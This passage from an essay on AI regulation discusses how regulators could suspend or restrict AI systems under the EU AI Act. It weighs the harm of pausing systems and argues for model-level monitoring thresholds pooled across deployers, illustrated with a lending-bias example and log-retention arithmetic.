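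The AI Act already has steps like these, starting with the deployer's duty to suspend a system on suspicion. The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Before imposing a fine, it has to establish the breach and let the company see the file and defend itself.

A pause can still do serious damage. A start-up with one product might prefer a fine to three months without sales. If the benefits office suspended its chatbot, people would have to get answers to 400,000 questions a year elsewhere, and those writing in a second language might get worse answers. The damage therefore depends partly on what replaces the system. A regulator could reduce it by first restricting the chatbot to simple questions, or by having the office return to the version it used before the error rate rose.

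Preset thresholds also work only if someone collects the data. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of the documents for FDA-authorised AI medical devices included plans for a forward-looking study after release. They would also authorise each deployment separately, because a model can be reliable in one task and poor in another. Separate authorisation makes sense for errors that depend on the setting, but 200 lenders could each stay within their threshold while the model they share disadvantaged women at all of them.

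A regulator could add a threshold for the model itself, based on the totals from every lender. At 100,000 applicants of each sex a year, the lenders would together take about seven months to collect the 58,000 cases per group needed to detect the half-point gap. By then, a lender that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have started deleting the earliest ones, so it would have to save its monthly totals before deleting the logs behind them.
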